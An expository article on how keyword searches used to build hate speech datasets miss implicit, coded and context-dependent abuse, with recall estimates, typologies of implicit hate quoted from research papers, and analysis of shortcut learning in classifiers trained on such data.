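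High recall limits how wrong a result can be. Suppose 40% of the hateful posts that a list matches are about women. The share among all hateful posts is lowest if none of the missed posts are about women (recall × 40%) and highest if all of them are (recall × 40%, plus the share of posts missed). With a recall of 69%, the true share is between 28% and 59%. With a recall of 6%, it is between 2% and 96%, so we can learn almost nothing from the dataset alone about whom hateful posts attack.

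People are also bad at thinking of search terms. Wankmüller cites research by Gary King and colleagues (2017), who found that one person's list contains only a small part of the relevant vocabulary and overlaps little with another person's. One likely reason is that remembering some words makes it harder to remember related ones. Merging lists that several people wrote independently helps somewhat, but it doesn't show how much is still missing.

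### Nigerian tweets without a hate word

NaijaHate, the Nigerian Twitter dataset, has both a keyword sample and a random sample, so it allows a direct estimate of recall. Tonneau and colleagues collected 2.2 billion tweets from 2.8 million users who gave a location in Nigeria. They drew two random sets of 100 million tweets from these, one for choosing training tweets and the other for test tweets.

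The keyword sample was built from 89 hate words and names for 12 frequently attacked groups. It included up to four tweets for each pairing of a hate word with a group, up to 50 for each of five words that combine a group's name with an insult, such as "fulanimal", and 50 for each group name on its own. The other training tweets came from active learning, in which a classifier repeatedly picks the next tweets to label. Some of the test tweets were random, and the rest were ones that ten classifiers had given high scores.

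| Sample | Tweets | Hateful tweets (approximate) | Hateful tweets with no seed keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | 1,607 | 530 | 7.5% |
| Active learning | 2,405 | 600 | 72.5% |
| High-scoring | 1,965 | 980 | 70.8% |
| Random | 29,999 | 48 | 93.8% |

The shares in the last column must count only the 89 hate words as seed keywords. Tonneau and colleagues define seed keywords more broadly, as the keywords used for the keyword sample, and the *Dataset Card for NaijaHate* confirms that these included both hate words and group names. But every tweet in that sample contains a group name or one of the five combined words, so if group names counted, the first figure in the column would be 0%. The 7.5% is about 40 tweets, which presumably came from those drawn for a group name.

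The random sample therefore puts the recall of the hate words at about 6%. It doesn't give the recall of the full list with group names, which must be at least as high and is probably much higher. A search for "northern", for example, would find the tweet about hating northern people.

However, group names match a lot of harmless text. Their frequencies on Nigerian Twitter add up to about 2% of tweets, while only 0.16% of tweets are hateful. Even if every hateful tweet named a group, only about one match in twelve would be hateful.

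The 93.8% comes from only 48 hateful tweets in the random sample, of which three contained a hate word and 45 did not. (The paper's limitations section gives the total as 49, but 48 fits both the 0.16% and the 93.8%.) A 95% confidence interval for the recall of the hate words runs from 1.3% to 17%, and even at the top of that range the list misses more than four fifths of hateful tweets. The small sample therefore doesn't threaten the main conclusion, but earlier moderation could, because Twitter may have removed some hateful tweets before the team collected the rest. If it removed tweets with slurs more often than others, the hate words would have had a higher recall among tweets as originally posted. Tonneau and colleagues suspect that Twitter removed very little.

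Some of the misses may come from spelling. The list has "idiot" and "idiots", so a search for whole words would not match "You idiotic Southerners", one of the dataset's examples of hate.

### Relative coverage

*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* illustrates what a keyword list misses with a Venn diagram of two overlapping circles, one for hateful posts and one for posts that contain a listed word. The overlap holds the hateful posts the list finds, the rest of the keyword circle holds harmless matches, and the rest of the hate circle holds the hateful posts the list misses. One of the paper's examples of a miss is a tweet that mocks Republicans for controlling all three branches of government and still getting nothing done. That tweet would not count as hateful under a definition that leaves out political groups.

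To avoid depending on a list, the team used pooling, in which classifiers trained on existing datasets nominate tweets for annotation. It then measured how much of the hate in the new dataset falls outside a keyword list, calling this relative coverage:

relative coverage = 100 × (N_T − N_TH) ÷ N_TH

N_T is the number of hateful posts in a dataset, and N_TH is how many of those contain a listed word. The list combined Hatebase and No Swearing, the two sources Founta's team used. The pooled dataset scored 14.6% and Founta's 10.4%.

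The paper describes relative coverage as the percentage of hateful posts without a known hate word, but its formula divides the posts without a listed word (misses) by the posts with one (hits), instead of by all hateful posts. A dataset with 100 hits and 100 misses therefore has a relative coverage of 100%, although only half of its hateful posts lack a listed word. The pooled dataset's relative coverage of 14.6% means that 12.7% of its hateful tweets have no listed word (14.6 ÷ 114.6), and Founta's 10.4% means 9.4%. The table shows several counts on both scales.

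| Dataset and who counted | Hateful tweets | With no listed word | Relative coverage | Share of hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled dataset, its own team | about 667 | about 85 | 14.6% | 12.7% |
| Founta, pooling team | about 4,560 | about 430 | 10.4% | 9.4% |
| Founta, Yin and Zubiaga | 4,965 | 2,292 | 86% | 46.2% |
| Davidson, Yin and Zubiaga | 1,430 | 22 | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| NaijaHate random sample | 48 | 45 | 1,500% | 93.8% |

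The two counts for Founta's dataset are hard to reconcile. Both teams took their words from Hatebase and No Swearing, but one team's share of hateful tweets with no listed word is about five times the other's. The teams may have used different versions of Hatebase or different matching rules. For instance, a program that looks for strings of letters instead of whole words would find "ass" in "class" and count fewer misses. Anyone who reports a list's recall should publish the exact list and the matching rule.

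### The assumed zeros

The pooling paper gives four other datasets, including Davidson's, Golbeck's and Waseem and Hovy's, a relative coverage of 0%. The team seems to have assumed these zeros instead of counting. It reasons that a dataset restricted to tweets with the listed words can't contain hateful tweets without them. That is nearly right for Davidson's dataset, which began with Hatebase. But Golbeck's team used its own short list, as did Waseem and Hovy, whose terms included topic words such as "immigrant".

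The zero for Waseem and Hovy's dataset also conflicts with the large amount of implicit abuse that Wiegand's and ElSherief's teams found in it. By the Wiegand team's count, the dataset's relative coverage would be 125%. Neither team used the pooling team's list, so their figures can't simply replace the zero, but they make it very implausible. They also undermine the claim that pooling covers more hate than every earlier method in the comparison, because Waseem and Hovy's dataset could well score higher than the pooled one on this measure.

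### Why one estimate is 94% and the other 13%

The 12.7% and the 93.8% are both shares of hateful tweets that contain no listed word, but the lists are very different. Yin and Zubiaga's version of Hatebase and No Swearing has 1,830 entries, whereas the Nigerian list has 89. Hatebase also includes everyday words that can appear in a hateful tweet by chance, and each of these chance matches reduces the number of misses.

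Language widens the gap because many words on the Nigerian list are in languages that are rare in Nigerian tweets. Only 26 of the list's 84 ordinary slurs are English, although 77% of random Nigerian tweets are. The list has 28 Yoruba and 12 Hausa words, but each of those languages accounts for only about 1% of the tweets. The pooling team, by contrast, used two sources particularly rich in English slurs and swear words.

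The most important difference is how the tweets were chosen. The Nigerian figure comes from a random sample. The pooling team also began with random tweets, but annotators saw only those that at least one classifier had scored above a threshold. The team trained five kinds of classifier on each of five datasets, at least four of which came from keyword searches. These classifiers are likely to give high scores to tweets with familiar slurs. A hateful tweet that no classifier scored above the threshold had no chance of being annotated, just like a post that doesn't match a keyword list.

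The pooled dataset supports this explanation. Although nobody searched for the listed words, 637 of the 946 tweets set aside for testing (67%) contain at least one, compared with the 32% that Yin and Zubiaga found in Founta's dataset. The comparison is loose because the two teams' counts of Founta's hateful tweets differ widely. The pooling team acknowledges that relying on earlier datasets is a limitation, but points out that classifiers also learn from the other words in a post and can find some hate without slurs.

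NaijaHate gives a rough size for this effect, because its list, country and annotators stay the same while the selection changes. The share of hateful tweets without a hate word is 93.8% in the random sample and about 71% in the two samples that classifiers helped choose. Selection by classifier thus seems to lower the share by about 23 percentage points, or by at least 10 if the random sample's true share is at the bottom of its confidence interval. Most of the remaining gap between 71% and 12.7% probably comes from differences in the lists, the languages and the definitions of hate. For example, the pooling team's annotators had to mark the derogatory or inciting language in a tweet, which may have favoured explicit abuse.

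Other counts fall between these two. In the random sample from Gab, 72% of hateful posts contain no swear word. *SWE2* (2024), which presents a hate speech classifier, checked 16,703 hateful posts against another dictionary of hate words and found none of its words in 4,425 of them (26%). Such a figure measures a list's recall only if the posts are a random sample of all hateful posts. If researchers found the posts with keywords, the share without a listed word will be too low.

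The best estimate of recall for a short slur list on a whole platform is therefore the Nigerian one, about 6%. That estimate doesn't apply to a long English list, whose recall could easily be several times higher. But the 87% that the pooled dataset seems to imply is almost certainly too high, because the annotators saw only tweets that a classifier had already flagged.

### Testing a list before using it

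A team can also test a list on a small set of posts before using it to collect data. For *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of online conflict over AI, researchers planned to search Reddit for terms such as "AI slop", "clanker" and "luddite". They first applied the search to 382 posts they had sampled by hand from polarised communities. A strict version of the search kept 113 posts (29.6%) and a looser one kept 156 (40.8%). Much of the conflict was in titles, images, memes and references that only made sense within the community.

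These percentages don't measure recall, because some of the 382 posts contain no conflict. To estimate recall, the researchers would have had to label every post and count how many of the hostile ones the rule kept. The result still led them to drop the keyword search and collect every post from the chosen communities.

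## What the missed abuse looks like

People can be abusive without using a slur, either by saying something harmful in ordinary words or by implying it. *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) makes this distinction in its dataset of Reddit conversations. An annotator can see that the tweet "My hate for northern people keeps growing" is hateful without any other context. Implied abuse may depend on an earlier message, a picture or local knowledge, so annotators can miss it even when they are given the text to label.

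### Stereotypes, jokes and other kinds

Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder (2021) give the most detailed count of these kinds in *Implicitly Abusive Language*. They took abusive posts from five English datasets, kept those with no word from the Lexicon of Abusive Words, and sorted a random sample of 500 from each dataset by hand. The table gives each kind's average, lowest and highest share across the datasets. The examples come from the same paper, except the one about women betraying their partners, which is from a later paper by the same researchers.

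| Kind | Example | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group cast as criminal or immoral ("perpetrator") | "Women betray their partners" | 15.0% | 2.4–22.0% |
| Other stereotype | "Men should drive and women should cook" | 12.4% | 2.0–20.0% |
| Joke | "What's better than winning gold in the paralympics? Walking" | 8.7% | 0–40.8% |
| Call for action | "He should be given 5000 volts!" | 2.8% | 1.0–4.6% |
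| Dehumanisation | "Headscarfed muslims waddle around our streets" | 1.9% | 0.6–3.0% |
| Euphemism | "Liberals are not very smart" | 1.8% | 0.6–3.8% |
| Rhetorical question | "Did Stevie Wonder choose these 'models'?" | 1.4% | 0.6–2.1% |
| Comparison | "You sing like a dying bird" | 0.4% | 0–1.4% |
| Sarcasm | "It's always fun watching sports with a woman in the room" | 0.4% | 0–1.0% |
| Other, needing background knowledge | "She still thinks she matters" | 16.8% | 2.4–30.4% |
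| Unknown | "Why so" | 23.9% | 10.8–37.8% |
| Explicit, but the word is missing from the lexicon | – | 14.5% | 7.8–34.4% |

Of the five samples, the one from Warner and Hirschberg's dataset must be smaller than 500, because the dataset has only about 240 abusive posts without a listed word. The sample's percentages are consistent with that size.

A stereotype can sound positive. "Jews are good at making money" could pass for a compliment, so a search for slurs or negative words would miss it. Many stereotypes also fit only one target, so the same sentence about women isn't abusive. Accusations of crime can target any group and use a more predictable set of verbs, such as "steal" and "lie". Dehumanising verbs are less obvious. A writer can use "waddle", "graze" or "mushroom" to liken people to ducks, cattle or fungus, but a list of hate words is unlikely to include them.

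Adding such verbs to a list would bring in a lot of harmless text. Wiegand, Eder and Ruppenhofer (2022), in *Identifying Implicitly Abusive Remarks about Identity Groups using a Linguistically Informed Approach*, collected English tweets in which a negative verb follows the name of one of four groups. Crowdworkers judged 56% of the 2,221 sentences abusive. Those they did not judge abusive included "Women dread return of Taliban overseas". The same verb can appear in both kinds of sentence. "Jews damage our souls" is abusive, while "Jews damage olive trees in West Bank" reports an event. The researchers found that abusive sentences tend to describe what a group supposedly always does, while harmless ones tend to describe what some of its members did on one occasion.

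Searching for the exact words of a stereotype can also return posts that oppose it. In the 2021 study, the researchers read 50 random tweets containing "homosexuality is unnatural", and in 76% of them the writer was reporting the claim and clearly opposed it.

The averages in the table don't show how common each kind of abuse is online. Almost all the jokes come from Social Bias Frames, a 2020 collection by Sap and colleagues that includes posts from Reddit forums for abusive jokes. Without it, the average share of jokes falls from 8.7% to 0.7%. Comparisons are rare in all five datasets. The researchers also checked a collection of comparisons that wasn't gathered to study abuse, and found that two thirds of the negative comparisons aimed at a person were abusive. About three quarters of those abusive comparisons contained no abusive word. Calls for violence may be rare partly because they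 are a crime in many countries.

### Why "no listed word" is only a proxy

Wiegand and colleagues were looking for implicit abuse, but 14.5% of the posts they read were explicit, containing abusive words that the lexicon lacked. Another 23.9% fitted no category. Some of these were as short as "RIP" or "Ouch!", and many needed a missing picture or link to make sense. The researchers could confirm the remaining 62% or so as some kind of implicit abuse. Explicit posts that the lexicon missed were most common in OffensEval, the collection of tweets that AbuseEval relabelled. There, 46% of abusive posts contain no listed word, but about a third of those were explicit, so at most 30% of the abusive posts are implicit.

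The proxy can also classify mostly implicit abuse as explicit. "Sneaky Jews are controlling the world through their banking" counts as explicit because "sneaky" is in the lexicon, although most of the abuse is in the stereotype. A keyword search would find this post but miss the same claim without "sneaky."

Definitions of "implicit" vary even more than word lists do. In *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) labelled 10,000 Persian tweets from 2013 to 2022 and found that only 7% of the hateful ones were implicit. By contrast, 94% of the hateful tweets in the Nigerian random sample contained no listed hate word. The figures are compatible because the Persian annotators counted any overt statement of hatred as explicit, with or without a slur. One of their explicit examples calls all mullahs "nothing but filth", which a slur list could easily miss.

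The way the Persian tweets were chosen probably also lowers the 7%. Half were random, but the other half came in equal numbers from ten bands of a hate classifier's scores, so that half included far more high-scoring tweets than a random draw would. If the classifier recognises open hate more easily than implied hate, the dataset overrepresents open hate.

Counting posts without a listed word therefore can't tell researchers how subtle the missed posts are. Many are perfectly blunt.

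### What hate groups post without slurs

Latent Hatred, the dataset that ElSherief and colleagues built from American hate groups' tweets from 2015 to 2017, uses a different set of categories. The team removed every tweet that contained a listed word or that Davidson's classifier labeled offensive.

In trials, crowdworkers sorting implicit tweets into finer categories agreed less than 30% of the time, so three trained research assistants sorted the 4,909 tweets instead. They rejected 756 (15%) as not hateful, which shows how uncertain the boundary is between implicit hate and other speech. The team then added to the rarer categories, using a classifier to find likely examples and taking others from the Gab Hate Corpus and Social Bias Frames.

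| Category | Example | Share before additions | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| White grievance | "Black lives matter and white lives don't? Sounds racist" | 35.0% | 24.2% |
| Incitement | Praise for "white brotherhood" | 28.3% | 20.0% |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | A question blaming Black people in Chicago for killing one another | 24.8% | 17.9% |
| Inferiority | "It's not a coincidence the best places to live are majority white" | 5.8% | 13.6% |
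| Irony | "Disney will be forced into hiring Americans" | 3.2% | 12.6% |
| Threats and intimidation | "All immigration of non-whites should be ended" | 1.4% | 10.5% |
| Other | – | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The last column mostly reflects how many tweets the team chose to add. Threats, for example, rose from 57 tweets to 666. The shares before the additions are more informative, but they describe what a few prominent accounts posted, not what ordinary users write. White grievance is the largest category here and doesn't appear in Wiegand's list. "Incitement" also covers tweets that praise a hateful ideology or boast of a group's unity without calling for violence.

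The tweets about Chicago and Disney at least name who or what they are about. A search for topic words could find them.

### Abuse that makes a group look odd

Some abuse contains no insults or negative words. In *Oddballs and Misfits*, Wiegand and Ruppenhofer (2024) studied sentences that portray a group as departing from everyday norms, such as "Gays sprinkle flour over their gardens for good luck" and "Asians do not use banks". This is a form of othering, or presenting people as not belonging. The claims need not be familiar stereotypes, and the one about flour presumably is not.

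The researchers tested whether oddness alone makes a sentence abusive. They asked crowdworkers to invent unusual behaviour for an unnamed "they", and one of the researchers wrote an ordinary counterpart to each sentence. "They wash clothing by hand", for example, was paired with a sentence about washing machines. The team then replaced "they" with each of seven groups and asked five members of the named group whether the result was abusive. On average, 86% of the labels matched the prediction that odd behaviour would be abusive and ordinary behaviour would not. The share was highest for Jews (91%) and lowest for women (82%).

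These sentences were invented, and the researchers dropped any that a rater thought unlikely to appear online. The match was 76% in a second set of 1,028 real Twitter sentences, so oddness is a strong sign of abuse but does not define it.

The researchers also estimated how common this kind of abuse is in seven earlier datasets combined. Only 5% of the abuse against identity groups lacked negative sentiment, and 80% of that showed the group departing from a norm. This kind therefore makes up about 4% of all abuse against identity groups, in the same range as dehumanisation or euphemism. Crowdworkers who compared 20 examples of each kind judged it more severe than euphemisms or abusive comparisons.

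A slur list can't find these sentences, and neither can a list of negative verbs. The researchers found their Twitter examples by searching for a group's name followed by an adverb, as in "Jews typically" or "Jews rarely". They kept only sentences that make sense without a picture, a thread or knowledge of the author.

### Replies that need the conversation

Some posts are abusive only in context. *Detecting Online Hate Speech Using Context Aware Models* (2017) gives the example of a comment on the Fox News website, "Just remember no trabjo no cervesa", which is misspelled Spanish for "no work, no beer". The comment responded to a story about work requirements for food stamp recipients, and it implies that Latino immigrants abuse the programme. Without the headline, it could be a harmless joke about work.

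Schouten and colleagues give a longer example, from a discussion of Ukrainian refugees who joined a Pride march in Warsaw. One user asks why the refugees think it is acceptable to protest in a country that isn't theirs. Several replies later, the same user writes "The other is cultural imperialism". A reader needs the thread to know that "the other" means refugees marching for gay rights.

Annotators who see such replies without the surrounding conversation have to guess. In *Annotating Hate Speech Towards Identity Groups*, Parent, Georgiades and colleagues (2025) had five people relabel 798 AbuseEval tweets that earlier annotators had marked as implicit abuse. Many of the tweets that caused the most disagreement needed more context. One praised someone's "Great Gun Control", concentration and steady hand, and ended "Way to Go Girl!" At least one annotator labelled it harmless, at least one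 labelled it abuse of an individual and at least one labelled it abuse of a group. The tweet addressed another user and contained a link, so the missing context was probably in their conversation or on the linked page.

Context can make a post seem less abusive as well as more. For *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (2021), crowdworkers labelled 8,018 tweets from Founta's dataset twice, once alone and once with the preceding conversation. The share labelled abusive fell from 18% without context to 10% with it. With context, the share was 12% for tweets with one earlier message and 6% for those with more than five.

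*Toxicity Detection* (2020) found the opposite. Workers labelled 10,000 comments without context and another 10,000 with the discussion title and the comment being answered. The share labelled toxic was 0.6% without context and 1.5% with it. Because the two sets contained different comments, this doesn't show how many labels would change if context were added. *Graphically Speaking* (2025) describes a smaller test by the same team, in which the same 250 Wikipedia comments were labelled with and without context. About 5% of the labels changed, mostly from non-toxic to toxic.

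The way the posts were chosen may explain the conflict. Founta's team added thousands of tweets because they contained a slur or swear word, and an earlier message can reveal that such a tweet is banter between friends. Few of the Wikipedia comments looked toxic on their own, so there were few that context could show to be harmless and more in which it could reveal abuse. This is only a guess, since the studies also differ in platform and in how much of the conversation they showed. If it is right, labelling posts without context overstates abuse among keyword matches and understates it among other posts.

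### Coded words and pictures

A coded term, or dog whistle, has an ordinary meaning for most readers and another for insiders. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023) gives the example of "cosmopolitan". Insiders recognise both the word and the kind of person using it, and infer that it means Jewish. Everyone else takes it literally, and a writer who is challenged can insist on the literal meaning.

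Adding the word to a keyword list solves only part of the problem. Most people who write "cosmopolitan" or "globalist" aren't using a code, so the search returns many harmless posts, and annotators who don't know the code will mark the hateful ones harmless too. *ToxiFrench* (2025) reports that some online circles use the French word "Suédois" (Swedes) as a sarcastic name for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. GPT-4o-mini interpreted a comment that something was "no more expensive than teachers and Swedes" as a price comparison. The paper notes that a human annotator who didn't know the code would probably make the same mistake.

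Some of the missed abuse is written in code. ElSherief and colleagues read 100 hateful tweets that their best classifier had missed, and 15 contained a coded symbol. These included "#WPWW", short for "white pride world wide", and triple brackets around a word, which mark someone as Jewish. A search program that ignores punctuation can't find the brackets.

Researchers have tried to keep up by looking for words that occur in the same contexts as known codes. *Using LLMs to discover emerging coded antisemitic hate-speech in extremist social media* (2024) assumes that people who use codes will invent new ones when the old ones no longer suffice, so its method proposes candidates to human monitors, along with the posts in which they appear. Someone who knows the group still has to decide whether each candidate is a code. In *IYKYK* (2025), a study of extremist jargon, experts also judged each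 candidate word with examples of its use.

Abuse that depends on a picture is even harder to detect, because the text may be completely innocent. A caption such as "my neighbours" becomes dehumanising above a photo of rats. Many datasets contain only text, and Wiegand and colleagues note that recovering the images later is laborious or impossible. Some of the posts they classed as unknown are probably this kind of abuse.

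### Local references and unnamed targets

In other posts every word has its ordinary meaning, but the reader has to know about a particular event to understand them. One tweet in the Persian dataset says that some people had better not talk about religion any more "when they hug Chávez's mother". It alludes to the religious controversy that followed when Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, the former president of Iran, embraced the mother of Venezuelan president Hugo Chávez at Chávez's funeral.

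Such references made up 48% of the implicit hate that Bokaei and colleagues found, ahead of sarcasm and figurative language at 36%. Annotators also agreed on them least, with a kappa of 0.43 compared with 0.55 for sarcasm. All three annotators were native speakers with graduate degrees who had lived in Iran for more than 20 years, so a shared language and country didn't guarantee that they recognised the same allusions.

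In 35% of the hateful Persian tweets, the writer didn't name the target directly. Adding group names to a keyword list would therefore still miss many hateful tweets in this dataset, even though most of them are blunt. Indirect references are much rarer in the tweets that Parent and colleagues relabelled. Of 375 group attacks for which they report how the writer referred to the group, only 25 left readers to infer which group was meant, for example by calling liberals "blue-haired pronoun-havers". Much of the difference may come from the subject matter. Three quarters of the Persian hate is political, and people attacking a government can often say "you" or "they".

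### Why sampling these posts isn't enough

Random sampling gives every post a chance of selection, but it doesn't show annotators the thread a post came from or explain coded language. Annotators who see only the text will mark some hateful posts as harmless, and any count of abuse based on their labels will leave those posts out.

This affects a keyword list's measured recall. In the earlier example of 10,000 posts, annotators found 29 hateful ones, and the list had matched 20 of them, a recall of 69%. Suppose the annotators now read the conversations and decide that five of the matches were friendly banter and that ten posts without a listed word were hateful. The list has then matched 15 of 34 hateful posts, and recall falls to 44%, even though the list and the posts haven't changed.

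To label posts in context, Schouten and colleagues divided Reddit discussions into chains of about five comments, each replying to the one before, and showed annotators the chain along with the original post. Even then, agreement on whether a comment was potentially toxic averaged only 0.42 (Fleiss' kappa), and agreement on whether it implied a stereotype was 0.03. Some of this disagreement was harmless. When the English annotators reviewed 47 comments, they often found they had described different implications that were both present.

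Showing annotators the conversation doesn't remove the effects of selection, either. Schouten's team used GPT-4o to pick out the roughly 10% of chains that seemed toxic, so any toxic chains it missed never reached the annotators. In *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026), coders recorded whether each reply agreed with the message it answered, which matters when someone simply endorses a hateful post. But 500 of the English texts came from a Gab dataset that other researchers had collected with hate keywords.

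## What classifiers learn from keyword-collected text

A classifier learns only from posts and their labels, which don't show that a keyword search selected the posts or what the search missed. If a listed word separates the labels well, training will give it a lot of weight because that is the easiest way to get the examples right. This pattern, called a shortcut, works within the dataset but fails on posts that use the word with a different meaning or express its usual meaning in other words.

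### How a listed word becomes a shortcut

The process is easiest to follow in a classifier that knows only whether a post contains a listed word. By Yin and Zubiaga's counts for Founta's dataset, 82.7% of tweets with a listed word are abusive or offensive, compared with 8.4% of the others. A logistic regression turns the presence of a word into a score, and the score into a probability:

score = a + b × (1 if the post contains a listed word, otherwise 0)

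probability of abuse = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

Training finds the values of a and b that best fit the labels, in this case −2.39 and 3.95. A tweet without a listed word scores −2.39, which corresponds to a probability of 8.4%. A tweet with one scores 1.56, or 82.7%. With a 50% threshold, the classifier flags every tweet that contains a listed word and no others. It therefore flags "We fought hard for queer rights" but misses "My hate for northern people keeps growing".

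A real classifier also gives weights to the other words in a post, and these can correct the mistake. For the second sentence to be classified correctly, "fought" and "rights" would together have to lower its score by more than 1.56. They get such weights only if the training data contains enough harmless posts in which words like these appear near a slur. Larger models start with a further disadvantage. BERT, a language model that Google trained on a large amount of general text, already associates slurs with offence before it is trained on any labelled tweets, as Yin and Zubiaga point out, and training on labelled posts can strengthen the association.

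### When nearly every post contains a slur

The shortcut depends on a contrast between posts with a listed word and posts without one. Davidson's dataset barely has that contrast, because 99% of its tweets contain a listed word. The table compares the results of two rules on three datasets. The first rule labels a post abusive or offensive if it contains a listed word and harmless if it doesn't. The second gives every post the dataset's more common label. The figures are derived from Yin and Zubiaga's counts.

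| Dataset | Correct with the keyword rule | Correct with one label for all | Gain from the keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | 88.8% | 67.9% | 20.9 points |
| AbuseEval | 73.4% | 67.1% | 6.3 points |
| Davidson | 83.7% | 83.2% | 0.5 points |

In Founta's dataset the rule classifies nearly nine in ten tweets correctly without taking their meaning into account. In Davidson's it is almost worthless, so a classifier needs other evidence to separate hateful, offensive and harmless tweets. That helps explain why BERT learned to recognise harmless uses of slurs better from Davidson's data than from the other two datasets.

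Davidson's dataset has a different weakness in that it contains few tweets without a listed word. Of these, 22 are hateful and 27 offensive, far too few for a classifier to learn from, and only 171 are harmless. Yin and Zubiaga found that BERT trained on this data usually labelled abuse without keywords as harmless. It also labelled some harmless tweets without keywords as offensive, which the versions trained on the other datasets seldom did.

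The two problems need different examples. A dataset like Founta's needs more harmless posts that contain slurs, and one like Davidson's needs more abusive posts that don't. Adding more tweets from the same slur search would not help with the second problem.

### Football as evidence of abuse

Any word can become a shortcut for a classifier if the way texts were selected ties that word to a label. Waseem and Hovy's dataset is the standard example. Wiegand and colleagues became suspicious of it in 2019 because classifiers did so well on it. Implicit abuse is harder to detect, so scores should be lower on datasets where less of the abuse is explicit. This was roughly true across the six datasets they compared, but a classifier reached 80.5 on Waseem and Hovy's data and only 71.8 on Warner and Hirschberg's, where more of the abuse is explicit.

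These scores are macro-averaged F1, on a scale from 0 to 100. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged posts that are abusive) with recall (the share of abusive posts that the classifier flags) and is low if either is low. Macro-averaging takes the mean of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. On a dataset in which 14% of posts are abusive, a program that labels every post harmless scores about 46.

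To find out what the classifier had learned, Wiegand and colleagues collected 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. The classifier labeled 70% of them (about 350) abusive. The researchers read the tweets and found that at most 5% (about 25) were abusive. Even if the classifier flagged all 25, at most about 7% of its flags were correct.

They also deleted words from the dataset, then trained and tested again.

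| Words available to the classifier | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| All | 80.5 |
| All but the 17 search terms | 76.3 |
| All but 25 topic words, such as "announcer" and "football" | 74.7 |

Wiegand and colleagues chose the 25 topic words from the 100 words most strongly associated with abuse, picking those that seemed unrelated to it. Deleting so few words, about 0.2% of the vocabulary, usually makes little difference to a classifier. Not all of the 4.2-point loss in the second row is due to a false association, because the search terms include the n-word and "feminazi", which are real evidence of abuse. The topic words are therefore a better test of false associations. Wiegand and colleagues consider even the drop from deleting the topic words an underestimate, because they looked only at the top 100 words and other misleading words remained.

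A classifier can also learn to recognise a writer. One account posted nearly all the racist tweets in this dataset, so anything typical of its style predicts the label. Two other research teams added information about authors to their classifiers and reported good results, but they tested only on this dataset. Knowing the habits of three accounts would help little on a platform where thousands of people post abuse.

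### Training on one dataset, testing on another

A shortcut that exists in only one dataset stops working in another, so researchers look for shortcuts by training a classifier on one dataset and testing it on another. Wiegand and colleagues did this with all six of their datasets. The table gives each classifier's score on its own dataset, its mean score on the other five, and its score on the Founta dataset.

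| Training data | Own data | Mean of the other five | Founta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | 88.2 | 69.7 | 85.8 |
| Founta | 87.3 | 69.4 | – |
| Razavi | 83.3 | 65.6 | 73.3 |
| Waseem and Hovy | 80.5 | 58.4 | 60.9 |
| Warner | 71.8 | 54.9 | 55.7 |
| Kumar | 70.4 | 62.6 | 65.9 |

Waseem and Hovy's data produced the largest drop, 22 points. Dataset size doesn't explain the drop. Razavi's dataset has 1,525 posts, less than a tenth as many as Waseem and Hovy's, yet the classifier trained on it did better on three of the four datasets used to test both. Kumar's Facebook comments, which researchers collected by topic, produced the smallest drop, though from the lowest starting point.

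Classifiers trained on Kaggle's Wikipedia comments and Founta's tweets scored about 85 on each other's data. Roughly three quarters of the abuse in both datasets is explicit, so a classifier that had learned only a few dozen swear words would also do well on both. The scores therefore don't prove that the classifiers had learned what abuse is. Cross-dataset tests are good at exposing a shortcut peculiar to one dataset, such as football, but they often miss one that most datasets share.

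Yin and Zubiaga's results support this reading. They trained BERT to distinguish abusive, offensive and harmless posts. Their scores are lower than Wiegand's because this task is harder than his two-way classification.

| Training data | Tested on AbuseEval | Tested on Davidson | Tested on Founta |
|---|---|---|---|
| AbuseEval | 63.4 | 46.6 | 58.2 |
| Davidson | 47.7 | 75.2 | 63.3 |
| Founta | 54.4 | 58.2 | 73.8 |
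| The two datasets not used for the test | 57.1 | 57.7 | 64.0 |

Classifiers transfer better between Davidson's and Founta's datasets than from AbuseEval to either. But when Yin and Zubiaga separated posts with and without listed words, they found that classifiers trained on AbuseEval were better at detecting abuse without keywords. The overall score doesn't show this advantage because most of the abusive and offensive posts in the other two datasets contain a keyword. Earlier researchers had concluded that datasets with more explicit abuse generalise better, but Yin and Zubiaga think this is true only for explicit posts.

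### Results with and without a keyword

Splitting the test posts by whether they contain a listed word is therefore more informative than a single score. In all three of Yin and Zubiaga's datasets, BERT strongly tended to classify posts without a listed word as harmless, even when annotators had labelled them abusive. It also flagged harmless posts that contained a listed word, but less often than it missed abuse without one. When abuse contained a slur, BERT often labelled it merely offensive. That mistake was most common with Davidson's data, where offensive tweets outnumber hateful ones by 13 to 1.

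*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* reports a similar test on its pooled dataset, for which earlier classifiers, rather than a keyword search, had selected the tweets. BERT's F1 for the hateful label was 47.8 on tweets with a listed word and 26.7 on tweets without one. Readers can work out the counts behind these scores from the published precision and recall.

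| Test tweets | Hateful | Hateful and flagged | Harmless | Harmless but flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No listed word | 15 | 4 (27%) | 294 | 11 (4%) |
| At least one listed word | 119 | 65 (55%) | 518 | 88 (17%) |

The test set has only 15 hateful tweets without a listed word. The 95% confidence interval for the share that BERT catches runs from about 8% to 55%, so the true rate might be no lower than for hateful tweets with a listed word. Of two older neural networks in the same test, one caught one of the 15 and the other caught two. The samples of harmless tweets are much larger and show a clear difference, with a listed word making a false flag more than four times as likely.

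A classifier that starts from slurs can still learn to flag text without them. Gao and colleagues paired their growing slur list with a small neural network, which they trained on the tweets flagged so far and on random tweets treated as harmless. Of the 483,298 tweets that the network flagged from the weeks around the 2016 US election, 172,137 contained none of the slurs or other terms the system had learned. In one of them, the writer complained that outsiders are told they are "just as entitled to the privileges of the tribe as insiders".

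Many of these extra flags were wrong. The slur list found an estimated 147,595 hateful tweets and the two components together found 214,997, so the network added about 67,400. It had flagged 248,714 tweets that the slur list hadn't, which implies that about 27% of those were hateful, compared with 56.5% of the slur list's matches. Still, only about 0.6% of random tweets from that period were hateful, so the network had learned a good deal from the words that tend to accompany slurs.

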